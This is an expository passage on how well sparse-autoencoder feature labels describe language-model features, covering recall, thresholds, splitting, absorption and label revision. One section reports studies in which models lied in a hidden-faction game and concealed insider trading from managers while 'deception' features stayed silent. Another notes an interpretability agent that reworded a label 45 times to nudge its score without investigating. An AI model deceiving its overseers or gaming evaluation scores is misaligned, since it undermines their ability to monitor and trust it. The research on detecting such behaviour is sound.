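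To test a label, Kopf and colleagues generated texts that fit it and compared the feature's activations on those texts with its activations on control texts. The score is the probability that a fitting text produces the higher activation, so 0.5 is chance. On neurons from the largest GPT-2 model, the best of the five labels from their method, PRISM, scored 0.85 on average, against 0.64 for OpenAI's single labels. That comparison favors PRISM, because the best of five labels will beat a single label even if the labels are no better. With five labels taken at random from other neurons, the best still scored 0.65. So PRISM does find at least one good label for many neurons, but its average label scored 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's. On SAE features, PRISM did no better than an existing single-label method.

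These scores also leave the original problem unresolved, because they measure whether a concept raises a neuron's activation, not what share of the neuron's firings the five labels cover together. A list of meanings should increase that share. The excerpts come only from the strongest activations in one corpus, so the list won't include meanings that are rare in that corpus or occur only in weaker firings.

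A label that lists everything a feature fires on describes the feature correctly, but it doesn't make the feature a better detector of any one thing on the list. Suppose that 40% of a feature's firings are on legal text, 35% on recipes and 25% on chess. The label "legal text, recipes or chess" has a precision of 1, but for somebody who wants to find legal text, 60% of the firings are still false positives.

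The last repair leaves the label alone and raises the threshold at which the feature counts as firing. The invented feature from earlier, which fires on 800 tokens and is right on 600 of them, can serve as an example. Its concept is present on 1,000 tokens. Suppose its firings divide by strength like this:

| Activation | Firings | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 5 | 250 | 245 | 5 |
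| 2 to 5 | 250 | 225 | 25 |
| 0 to 2 | 300 | 130 | 170 |

Each threshold keeps the rows above it and discards the rest:

| Threshold | Firings kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 600 ÷ 800 = 0.75 | 600 ÷ 1,000 = 0.60 |
| 2 | 500 | 470 ÷ 500 = 0.94 | 470 ÷ 1,000 = 0.47 |
| 5 | 250 | 245 ÷ 250 = 0.98 | 245 ÷ 1,000 = 0.245 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 2 is worthwhile for most purposes, since it removes 170 false firings and loses 130 correct ones. Raising it from 2 to 5 removes only 25 more false firings and loses another 225 correct ones, or nine for every false firing removed. A threshold of 5 might still suit someone collecting clean examples, but it certainly doesn't suit someone who concludes that the concept is absent whenever the feature doesn't fire, because the feature then misses three quarters of the concept's occurrences.

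Templeton and colleagues report that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without much increase in the SAE's reconstruction error. Some newer SAEs build in this thresholding. Those in Karne's study learn a separate threshold for each feature during training and set any activation below it to zero.

Raising the threshold can never increase recall, and it improves precision only if the weaker firings are wrong more often than the stronger ones. If a neuron responds just as strongly to recipes as to legal text, a higher threshold discards both at the same rate. The BERT neurons often had this problem. In 38% of the comparisons between two datasets, the ten sentences from each that activated the neuron most strongly had overlapping activation ranges, so no threshold could cleanly separate the two datasets' patterns.

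## When the concept appears and the feature stays silent

If the concept appears and the feature doesn't fire, that refutes the claim that the feature fires on all occurrences of the concept, but not the claim that it fires only on them. A user can trust a firing as much as before, but can't take the lack of one as proof that the concept is absent.

Silence can still be evidence of absence, and its strength depends on recall:

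P(concept | silent) = P(concept) × (1 − recall) ÷ (1 − firing rate)

Suppose 10% of a batch of transcripts contain deception, and a "deception" feature never fires on the others. If its recall is 0.6, it fires on 6% of the transcripts and misses another 4% that are deceptive. The chance that a transcript is deceptive when the feature is silent is 4 ÷ 94, or 4.3%. If its recall is 0.9, the chance is 1 ÷ 91, or 1.1%. A reviewer who wants to skip the transcripts on which the feature is silent therefore needs at least a rough estimate of its recall.

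### Why activating examples can't show the misses

Even a complete list of a feature's firings isn't enough to calculate its recall. If a feature fires on the same 600 Arabic tokens and nothing else in two corpora, its recall is 0.6 in a corpus with 1,000 Arabic tokens and 0.1 in a corpus with 6,000.

The texts needed to measure recall are harder to collect. Templeton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they had more difficulty quantifying sensitivity than specificity, partly because it is hard to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way. For example, a language model asked to write about transit infrastructure might produce mostly text about trains and bridges, and a feature could activate on that text but not on text about ring roads and aqueducts.

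Their other reason is that the label may be too broad, because the feature may represent something narrower than its examples suggest. The feature would then fail on text chosen to fit the label, even if it responded perfectly to what it does represent. They expected this problem to get worse as concepts become more abstract.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports one basic check on the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The researchers took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, removed any English in parentheses, and ran each version through Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature fired strongly on all of them, and no other feature had a higher average activation on any. This is good evidence that the feature isn't limited to English. But the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article about the bridge is a very central example of the concept, so the check gives little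 evidence about whether the feature fires on passing mentions.

### The same features on ordinary text

Two months later, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson of Anthropic published a larger test on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's site for interpretability research. They had Claude rate snippets of existing text for relevance to a feature's concept, then checked whether the feature fired anywhere in the most relevant snippets. Using existing text avoids the bias of generated text, but the result still depends on how the label is worded.

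They tested the features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions, whose strongest activations had fitted their labels well. The features did not fire on most of the relevant snippets. Claude gave a relevance rating of 10 to a passage about the molecules that stop nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue, but the brain sciences feature did not fire on it. The transit feature did not fire on a discussion of ring roads and tunnel-boring machines, nor did the tourism feature fire on a description of Angkor Wat, though Claude rated both 9.

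Turner and his co-authors counted how many of the snippets rated 9 or above made each feature in the dictionary fire. The three well-known features ranked between the top 0.1% and the top 10%, far from the most sensitive. The most sensitive feature for brain sciences seemed to respond to descriptions of experimental methods in studies of human subjects, which aren't always about the brain. The researchers could not work out what the most sensitive feature for transit represented. Only tourism had a feature that fired on every snippet and also fitted the concept reasonably well, since it responds to the history of tourist attractions. Even that feature missed some snippets when the researchers lowered the relevance cutoff.

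Other related features fired on many of the tokens that the original features missed. One of them favours tokens very close to the word "brain", where the brain sciences feature often doesn't fire. The prefixes that the Arabic script feature missed followed the same pattern. The researchers concluded that the sensitivity of one feature is a poor guide to how well the whole SAE captures a concept. Even with several features together, they couldn't account for every clear instance of a concept, so the dictionary may lack some of what the model represents.

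### Feature splitting

One reason a concept can be spread over several features is that larger dictionaries make finer distinctions. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their SAE with 1 million features, two in the one with 4 million, and eleven in the one with 34 million. Researchers call this feature splitting. If the eleven features divided all mentions of San Francisco equally and without overlap, each would have a recall of about 0.09 under the label "San Francisco", even if none of them fired on anything else.

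*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a clean split in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. In one of these SAEs, one feature fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". If both are labeled "starts with L", each fails to fire on the tokens that activate the other.

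They detect splits by training a simple classifier on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. They score each classifier by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and count a split whenever one more feature raises F1 by more than 0.03. For "L", the second feature raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later one raised it by less than 0.01.

Splitting is a fairly harmless cause of low recall. A narrower label, such as "starts with capital L", makes the "all" claim true again. A user who needs the broad concept can instead treat it as present whenever any of the split features fires. This can only raise recall, but it can lower precision, because the group fires falsely whenever any member does.

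*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) shows both effects in vision SAEs, using bird photographs that people had labelled with attributes such as the colour of the underparts. In all four kinds of SAE tested, a well-chosen group of features matched these attributes better than any single feature did. Adding more and more features without regard to their relevance made the match steadily worse.

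### Feature absorption

The other mechanism makes a feature miss examples that are much harder to describe. Chanin and colleagues found it while studying first letters, a concept with almost no borderline cases. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small model, prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word for the model to complete in the same way. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to recognise each letter from the model's full list of activations at the new word. They then picked the SAE feature most closely aligned with each letter's probe.

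None of the SAEs matched the probes. In one SAE, feature 6510 looks like a detector of words that start with "S", with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most such tokens but not on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085 fires on "short" instead. It responds to variants of that one word, such as "short" and "SHORT", so anyone who looked up its examples would label it as a feature for that word.

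Feature 1085 also carries the information about the letter. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it activates about five times as strongly as the main feature normally does, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Zeroing feature 1085 reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than removing any other feature did. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from feature 1085, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect. They call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed the general one.

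Training produces this arrangement because it penalizes the total size of the SAE's feature values. The word "short" always starts with "S", so an SAE with separate features for the word and its first letter would have to activate both every time the word appears. By building "starts with S" into the "short" feature, the SAE can activate just one.

Chanin and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Let p be the direction for the general, or parent, concept ("starts with S") and c the direction for the specific, or child, concept ("short"). Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. The activations are p on other S words and p + c on "short". Now give the two SAE features these weights, where δ is a number between 0 and 1:

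- The parent feature has encoder weights p − δc and decoder direction p.
- The child feature has encoder weights c and decoder direction c + δp.

At δ = 0 there is no absorption, and at δ = 1 it is complete. The features then behave as follows:

| Input | Parent feature | Child feature | Rebuilt activations | Total penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p (other S words) | 1 | 0 | p | 1 |
| p + c ("short") | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)p + c + δp = p + c | 2 − δ |

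The SAE rebuilds the activations perfectly whatever δ is, so only the penalty depends on δ. Suppose the parent concept is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always together with the parent. The average penalty is then 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × (2 − δ) = 0.30 − 0.05δ. It is lowest at δ = 1, where the parent feature is silent whenever the child is present. The parent feature then fires on 20% of inputs rather than 25%, so its recall drops to 0.8 while its precision stays at 1.

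The proof compares only weights of this form, but the researchers also trained a small SAE on artificial data with the same two rates and two further, independent concepts. It learned the fully absorbed arrangement. When they made all four concepts independent without changing the rates, the SAE recovered each of them perfectly. Absorption also appeared in an SAE that limits how many features can be active instead of using a penalty. Absorption helps there too, because using one fewer feature lets the SAE activate another to represent something else.

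Real concepts vary in strength and don't always overlap so neatly, so absorption can be partial. When the researchers varied the parent concept's strength, the parent feature activated at 1.00 on a typical input without the child and only 0.22 on one with it. When the parent concept was somewhat weaker than usual, at 0.75, the feature didn't fire at all if the child was present. Raising a feature's threshold to remove false firings can therefore cause misses, because some weak firings are correct ones that absorption has weakened. A threshold of 0.5, for example, would turn the 0.22 firing into a miss.

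### How common absorption is

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example of how to score absorption. Of ten tokens that start with "S", the main feature fires on seven, so its recall is 70%. If other features cover the remaining three, the absorption score is 30%.

Chanin and colleagues use a stricter measure. They start with tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which the main feature and any others it has split into are all silent. They count absorption only if a single other feature is aligned with the probe and has a much larger effect on the model's answer than the rest. The absorption rate is the number of such tokens divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. It excludes partial absorption and absorption by several features at once, so it probably understates the problem. They still found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds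 of public ones.

The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in SAEs that allow fewer active features per token. SAEs with few active features also tended to learn first-letter features with high precision and low recall, while those with many tended to learn features with low precision and high recall. A developer who adjusts an SAE until its features look clean may therefore lower their recall without seeing any sign of it in the activating examples.

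Unlike splitting, absorption can't usually be fixed with a better label. An accurate label for feature 6510 would be something like "starts with S, except for 'short' and whichever other words have absorbed it", which nobody could write without first finding the exceptions.

First letters are unusually easy to test, and unusually many specific concepts fall under them, since every word has a first letter. The rates for them may therefore not carry over to concepts such as deception. But the mechanism requires only a general concept that is present whenever a specific one is. If an SAE has a feature for insurance fraud, the proof gives some reason to worry that its "fraud" feature may not fire on insurance fraud.

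### Testing sensitivity without a label

A study that covers features of all kinds has to find test texts without knowing in advance what each feature represents. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, do this by leaving out the label. Their method has four steps:

1. Search 2 million tokens of text for places where the feature fires, and cut out 15 short excerpts. Ten are the strongest, and the other five are a sample that favours stronger activations.
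2. Show the excerpts to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and have it write 10 new texts that share whatever the excerpts have in common.
3. Run the new texts through the model that contains the feature.
4. Report the share of new texts on which the feature fires.

The result measures recall for a concept defined by the examples rather than by a description of them, so a poorly worded label can't explain a low score. In early trials, the researchers found that adding an automatically written label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because such labels are sometimes too general.

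They applied the method to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features. Most of the features they tested did well. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated interpretability test, and so would normally pass as well understood, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

Chance can't explain these numbers, even though ten texts is a small sample for one feature. A feature that fires on 90% of suitable texts would fire on five or fewer out of ten about once in 600 tries, so chance would produce about two such features among 1,347.

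A more serious worry is that GPT-4.1-mini might have written unsuitable texts. The researchers checked this with a blinded comparison of 102 cases, all from features with high interpretability scores. In each, an annotator saw several activating excerpts and one new text, and rated how closely the new text resembled the excerpts. The new text was either a generated text that had failed to activate the feature, a real activating excerpt, or a text generated for another feature.

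| New text | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, feature did not fire | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable", one case "unrelated" |
| Real activating excerpt | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Generated for another feature | 16 | all "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

So people could barely tell the misses from the hits. One author helped with the annotation, but the blinding should have kept this from favouring either group. The comparison can't rule out that a feature responds to a regularity people don't notice. The feature could then be working perfectly, and people would be wrong about what its examples have in common. This makes little difference to a user, because the feature would still be silent on text that anyone would expect to activate it.

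Some of the misses may occur because the generated texts begin abruptly. In about 30% of the texts, five or fewer tokens come before the one that is supposed to activate the feature, and these texts failed to activate it more often. Eight features had a sensitivity of zero despite an interpretability score above 0.9, and the researchers think abrupt openings may explain three of these cases.

### Which features the study left out

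These figures cover only 2,061 of the 10,000 features the researchers sampled. They dropped any feature for which they couldn't find 15 activating excerpts, and any that stopped firing on more than a tenth of its excerpts when these were shortened. The second rule makes the test fairer, since a feature that needs a long context can't be expected to fire on a short text. But together the rules favour common and simple features. Rare features, which may include many that matter for safety, are mostly absent, and nobody knows whether their sensitivity is better or worse.

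Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. Across 29 Gemma Scope SAEs, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for how often features fire. It also appeared in seven other families of smaller SAEs, including Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed to avoid problems that come with size.

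Absorption is a more likely explanation for this than clean splitting, because an absorbed feature doesn't fire on some texts that closely resemble its own examples. With clean splitting, a feature for capital "L" has only capital "L" in its excerpts, so the generated texts should also contain capital "L" and the feature should pass. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger dictionaries, and Tian and colleagues found higher sensitivity in SAEs that allow more active features per token. Both findings fit absorption, but the sensitivity study didn't check which other features fired on the missed texts, so the cause is still a guess.

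### The same sentence in another script

A feature can also respond reliably to a concept in one form of text and unreliably in another. Karne tested this with translations, using 300 sentences from news, children's and travel texts in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is especially useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A program can convert one to the other without losing anything, so the two versions of a Serbian sentence differ only in their characters.

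Karne ran every version through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which SAE features fired on the last token. To find features that track meaning, he paired each feature with the sentences for which it fired on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase. Those two texts differ in language, alphabet and wording. He also required the feature's label to describe content, such as "diseases and conditions", rather than grammar or language. For each other version c of the sentences, the miss rate is

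miss rate(c) = number of pairs in which the feature is silent on version c ÷ number of all pairs

which is 1 minus recall on the selected pairs. The rates at the earliest and latest of the four layers he tested were:

| Version | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

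At layer 53, the features missed Serbian text 30.1% of the time on average, about four times as often as reworded English. At layer 16, the ratio was about 1.4. One feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on every version of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier except the one in Serbian Cyrillic.

Karne treats the gap between languages as an upper bound because of how he chose the pairs. He chose only pairs in which the feature had already fired on the English original and the Russian paraphrase. The English paraphrase and the Russian original reword those texts, so the feature was less likely to miss them. He did not use the Serbian texts to select pairs. Some of the fourfold difference therefore comes from the selection, and a fairer comparison would probably show a smaller one.

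The comparison between the two alphabets doesn't have this problem, since neither had an advantage. At layer 53 the features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin, and the difference can't be due to meaning or wording. Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text most common in a model's training data. English makes up over 40% of web pages in a large public crawl, Russian 6% to 7% and Serbian less than 0.3%. Serbian websites also seem to use the Latin alphabet more than the Cyrillic. The order of the miss rates fits this explanation, although the study has no direct evidence about the model's training data.

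These rates are limited evidence of how a monitor would perform because Karne looked only at the last token. A feature he counts as silent may have fired earlier in the sentence. He also didn't check whether a more general feature fired in its place.

A feature may also miss a reworded text without being faulty. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), which measures whether features stay active when a text is rewritten with the same meaning, notes that some rare features may encode details of wording that the rewriting removes. Karne's restriction to labels about content largely answers this objection. If a feature responds to particular words, it may still be a good feature, but "diseases and conditions" is the wrong label for it.

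Misses that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones, even when average recall is the same. If a feature with a recall of 0.6 missed occurrences at random, its chance of missing all five mentions of a concept in a document would be 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so a reader could safely treat silence over the whole document as absence. But if the feature misses the concept because the document is in Serbian Cyrillic, it may well miss all five, and a longer document doesn't help. The same is true of absorption when a document keeps using the one word that the feature doesn't fire on.

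### Deception features that did not fire

Assuming that a concept is absent because its feature is silent would be especially harmful if the feature is supposed to detect lying. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested such features in a game based on *Secret Hitler*, in which players belong to hidden factions. The language model receives a transcript of five finished rounds and learns that it is the secret leader of one faction. The other players demand to know its allegiance. It will probably lose if it tells the truth but may win if it lies. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

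The researchers then looked at Gemma Scope features whose automatic labels mention deception. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lying transcripts. They were also inactive on selected examples from an earlier experiment, in which a model acting as a stock trader hid its insider trading from its managers. Only one feature they examined, about secrecy in interactions, fired reliably.

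This evidence is preliminary. The researchers had no computing budget, ran between 2 and 30 games per model, and described the features as dormant in most examples without giving each feature's recall. The prompt also told the model to play ruthlessly to win, so its lies may differ from those it would tell without that instruction. Still, a few clear lies on which the feature does not fire are enough to refute the label "deception and manipulation" if the label implies that the feature fires whenever the model deceives somebody.

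It is less clear that the label implies this. A labelling model is given texts that activate a feature, and texts about deception usually mention it openly: a character betrays a friend, or a reporter exposes a fraud. A player who lies by announcing "I am a Liberal" doesn't mention deception. A feature could fire on every discussion of lying without firing on any actual lie. Templeton and colleagues similarly warned that, for their own deception features, knowing about lies is different from telling them. The features' silence therefore refutes the reading that matters for safety monitoring, that they fire on lies, but it may not refute the narrower reading that they fire on discussions of lying. Whether the label or the feature is at fault is a separate question.

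An SAE may still contain some trace of lying even when these features are inactive. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran a second experiment with 149 prompts about insider trading and compared the responses in which a Llama model made the trade with those in which it refused. The patterns of activation across all the features together were visibly different between the two groups. However, the features that differed most had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "securities market regulation", which weakens the evidence because they may simply reflect whether the model made the trade.

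*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) is a more direct test. It compares lie detectors trained on the raw activations of Gemma 2 27B with detectors trained on the SAE features computed from those activations. On most datasets, the detectors trained on features did about as well or slightly worse. Taken together, the features therefore kept most of the raw activations' information about lying, at least at the one layer tested. But to use that information, the researchers had to train a classifier on known examples of lying. Someone who picks a single feature to monitor because of its label skips that step, so they don't find out how many lies the feature misses.

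## Whether the label, the feature or the test is at fault

A counterexample is a case where a feature's activity doesn't match the result of a test for the concept, as when a model lies and its "deception and manipulation" feature doesn't fire. A person, a computer program or a language model can do the testing. The mismatch can have three causes. The label may name the wrong concept, such as deception when the feature responds to discussions of deception. The feature may respond so erratically that no sensible label fits it. Or the test result may be wrong, in which case the counterexample isn't real.

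### Rewording a label after it fails

The label is easier to change than the feature or the test, and a researcher can change it to fit any counterexample. If a feature labelled L fires on a text x that doesn't contain L, the label can become "L or x". If the feature doesn't fire on a text y that does contain L, the label can become "L, except y". Enough of these changes will bring precision and recall to 1 on every text tested so far. In the extreme case, the label becomes "whatever makes this feature fire", which no text could refute but which is useless to a reader.

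Rewording the label is still often right, because first labels are guesses from a few examples. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) say in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatic labels tend to be too broad. In 2023, OpenAI found that it could raise scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and then revise its labels based on the activations.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of language-model agents that repeats this cycle. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, labelled one feature from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as responding to English contractions with "n't". The agents tested the feature on "won't" and "don't", found that it activated on neither, and narrowed the label to "can't".

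That change is legitimate because the new label makes predictions about texts that didn't prompt the change. It predicts that the feature won't fire on "isn't" or "shouldn't" and will fire on "can't" in sentences nobody has tried. New tests could refute either prediction.

Suppose a feature labelled "words starting with sta" fires on "station" and "static" but not on "state". The label "words starting with sta, except state" fits these results, but the exception covers only the word that prompted it. If the feature also missed "status", we could add a second exception. If we can add an exception for every miss, no result can count against the claim that the feature represents a concept. The reworded label may correctly describe when the feature fires, but anyone using the feature to find words that start with "sta" will still miss "state".

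Han and colleagues compared their revised labels with Neuronpedia's on new text, using ten features from each of 12 layers across three models. Texts written from the revised labels activated the features more reliably in all 12 layers, and in one layer the score rose from 0.12 to 0.67. This measure favours narrow labels, because a text about "can't" will activate the feature whether or not the feature also fires on other things. The revised labels also predicted activations on held-out text better in 11 layers and equally well in the other, but these gains were smaller.

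Revising a label without running new tests can become a search for wording that scores well. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe an agent that tested four theories about a feature, then rephrased the feature's label 45 times trying to raise its score by 2%, without investigating the feature further.

A rule for when to stop revising a label also helps. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) tests each candidate label on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that shouldn't. If labels with different meanings do about equally well, it marks the feature as polysemantic and reports them all. For one feature, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" still scored about the same. With the two strongest labelling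 models, a revised label beat the original for about 80% of features. This is weaker evidence for revising labels than it seems, because the system made up to four revisions, and if all five labels were equally good, a revised one would come first 80% of the time by chance.

Another safeguard is to state what would count as failure. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) required a "reasoning" feature to fire on reasoning, to keep firing when the reasoning is reworded, and not to fire on other text that contains typical reasoning phrases. They tested candidates in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few associated words, such as "wait", into text without reasoning activated 45% to 90% of the candidates. For the remaining features they analysed, a language model wrote counterexamples to the claims that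 the feature fires only on reasoning and that it fires on all reasoning. None of these features met all the conditions. The counterexamples refute the strict claims, but they don't show how common failures are, because they came from a deliberate search. Many of these features might deserve the label "words common in written reasoning". A researcher could reasonably adopt that label, as long as they also admit that the claim about reasoning was false.

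### Two faulty tests

Bricken and colleagues tested their DNA feature with the same kind of program as their Arabic script feature, treating DNA as a random sequence of A, T, C and G. The feature sometimes seemed to fire falsely, on text where the program found no DNA. But when the researchers read a random selection of examples, they found that in all but two of the disagreements the feature had fired on real DNA. The program had rejected it because it contained something other than those four letters, such as the space in "TGG AGT".

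Some disagreements are harder to classify. The feature fires on the punctuation before the bases in "5'-TCT", which isn't DNA but shows that DNA comes next. In another case, it misses the start of a DNA sequence and fires one token later. A language model processes text from left to right, so the first letters of a sequence may not yet be recognisable as DNA.

The test for base64, by contrast, was too broad. Base64 is a way of writing binary data with 64 ordinary characters, and the program looked for random strings of those characters. It also accepted hexadecimal strings, which use only the digits and the letters A to F. The test counted these as misses, but the base64 feature was right not to fire on them, since the dictionary has another feature for hexadecimal. The correlation between the program's results and the feature's activations was 0.38, compared with 0.8 for DNA, and Bricken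 and colleagues mostly blame the program. But the feature also fails to fire on single digits inside real base64 text, where yet another feature fires. The correlation can't separate these real misses from the program's errors.

A test that is too strict creates apparent false firings, and one that is too lenient creates apparent misses. For rare concepts, even a slightly lenient test can make measured recall far too low. The invented feature has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60, and its concept is present on 1,000 of 1,000,000 tokens, so it fires on 800 tokens, 600 of them correctly. If the test wrongly finds the concept on 0.1% of the other 999,000 tokens, it adds 999 false occurrences, and the feature fires on almost none of them. Measured recall drops to about 600 ÷ 1,999, or 0.30, while precision barely changes. If the test instead misses a random 10% of the real occurrences,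 measured precision drops to 540 ÷ 800, or 0.675, and recall stays at 0.60.

Language models make such mistakes too. Puri and colleagues compared ratings by GPT-4o mini, their usual rater, with those of the stronger GPT-4o. GPT-4o rated a concept as absent in 243,233 cases, and the smaller model agreed in 93.4% of them. The two disagreed in the other 16,000 or so, while GPT-4o rated the concept as clearly present in only 19,716 texts. Many of these disagreements may be harmless, because FADE, the team's evaluation method, drops texts rated as partly containing the concept.

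Rereading the texts on which the feature and the test disagree can reveal errors in the test. But rereading only those texts can raise the feature's measured precision and recall and never lower them, because it misses the texts on which the feature and the test are both wrong. A fairer check also includes some texts on which they agree, and hides from the reader whether the feature fired.

### The four measures in FADE

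Most scores can't show whether the label, the feature or the test is at fault. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that the usual procedure makes it hard to separate the writing and testing of labels from the interpretability of the features themselves. One solution is to leave out the label, as Tian and colleagues did when they measured sensitivity from examples. FADE keeps the label but adds three measures to purity, each of which can fail for a different reason.

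Clarity tests whether the label is precise enough to produce texts that activate the feature. A language model writes texts from the label, and the researchers compare the activations on them with those on random natural texts. If P is the probability that a written text gives a higher activation than a random one, then

clarity = |2P − 1|

Suppose a feature fires on 60% of the written texts and none of the random ones. Counting ties as half, P is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so clarity is 0.6, the same as recall on the written texts. Clarity therefore mainly tests the "all" claim. False firings on things that seldom occur in random text barely lower it.

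Responsiveness applies the same formula to the rated natural texts used for purity, comparing those that clearly contain the concept with those that don't. Like purity, it falls with both kinds of error, but not to the same extent. An invented example has two features, whose firings are all equally strong, and a sample of 1,000 texts, 100 of which contain the concept.

| Feature | Precision | Recall | Responsiveness | Purity |
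|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on all 100 texts with the concept and 100 others | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Fires on 50 texts with the concept and no others | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Purity is almost the same for both features, so it can't show which claim fails. Responsiveness is much lower for the feature that misses half the concept. When the concept is rare in the sample, responsiveness is therefore mostly evidence about the "all" claim, and low purity with high responsiveness suggests that the "only" claim fails.

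Faithfulness bears on neither claim. It measures whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write about the concept:

faithfulness = (R − R₀) ÷ (1 − R₀)

Here R₀ is the share of outputs containing the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R is the highest share at any other setting. If R is no higher than R₀, the score is zero.

Some combinations of scores suggest whether the label, the feature or the test is at fault. One feature responds to the idiom "under someone's belt", but its label is "belt". Clarity is low, presumably because a language model asked to write about belts writes about clothing. Responsiveness and purity are high, probably because the researchers chose the natural texts by activation level and few of those texts mentioned ordinary belts. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE features with this pattern, whose labels were close to the right concept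 but not precise enough.

Other combinations are ambiguous. Low responsiveness and low purity can both result from an overly broad label or from a feature that misses its concept erratically. Changing the label while keeping the feature and the test the same can separate these causes. Puri and colleagues did this for a set of SAE features, replacing Neuronpedia's labels with their own. Average clarity rose from 0.43 to 0.57, responsiveness from 0.67 to 0.78 and purity from 0.60 to 0.69. At least that much of the shortfall was due to the original labels. However, the researchers had used FADE to refine their prompts, so their labels may suit these measures better than they suit human readers.

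Comparing labels can also reveal a fault in the test. Parkhamchuk and Payne had interpretability experts label 27 features after careful investigation. A language model then used the labels to predict which texts activate each feature. It was right 58% of the time with the expert labels and 85% with automatic ones. One expert wrote that a feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This label scored 59%, while the simpler automatic label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. Another expert label scored below chance even though it was accurate when people tested it by hand. At least some of the low scores therefore seem to come from the language model's difficulty in applying detailed labels.

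### Comparing neighbouring features

If one feature has taken over part of another's concept, examining either feature alone may not reveal this. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool that displays pairs of features with similar decoder directions side by side. Three experts used it to diagnose a 16,384-feature SAE trained on Gemma 2 9B.

One expert found a real case of the "sta" example. Feature 13143 fired on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while feature 13256 fired only on "state". Each label fitted its feature's examples, so nothing looked wrong until the expert compared the two features. The boundary between the features is arbitrary, much like the gaps that absorption leaves, and the fault lies with the SAE.

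Such pairs seem to be rare, since the experts' final counts were 57, 18 and 42 features. Among the features they inspected by hand, the experts blamed the feature 61 times because its examples had no coherent pattern, and blamed the label only 20 times for missing a pattern. The tool steered them towards ambiguous cases, so these numbers aren't estimates for the whole SAE.

Automated scores were poor at finding the incoherent features. A rule based on Kim and colleagues' default score thresholds identified only 10% of them and classed 58% as well explained. The experts identified 67% to 87% in their sessions. One of the researchers, who consulted a language model's reasoning, decided the correct answers, so those answers are also a judgment.

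An expert who finds no pattern may also have overlooked one. For one feature, an expert searched the examples for the labelled concept, "missing", and found few matches. On a closer look, the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted the label. Kim and colleagues suspect that reading the label first influenced this decision. If so, the expert may have accepted the label too readily, and the first search may have been the fairer test.

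### One label on many features

A label can describe a feature correctly and still not distinguish it from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features from two language models that researchers had labelled by hand. The researchers used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with another feature. The label "plural nouns" was used for 101 of them. On average, knowing a feature's label narrowed the 722 possibilities to the equivalent of about seven.

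If two features in the same SAE have the same label, that is a reason to doubt the "all" claim. Suppose neither ever fires when the concept is absent. If one fires on a token and the other doesn't, the concept is present and the other feature has missed it. So unless the two always fire on the same tokens, the "all" claim is false for at least one of them, even though the "only" claim is true of both.

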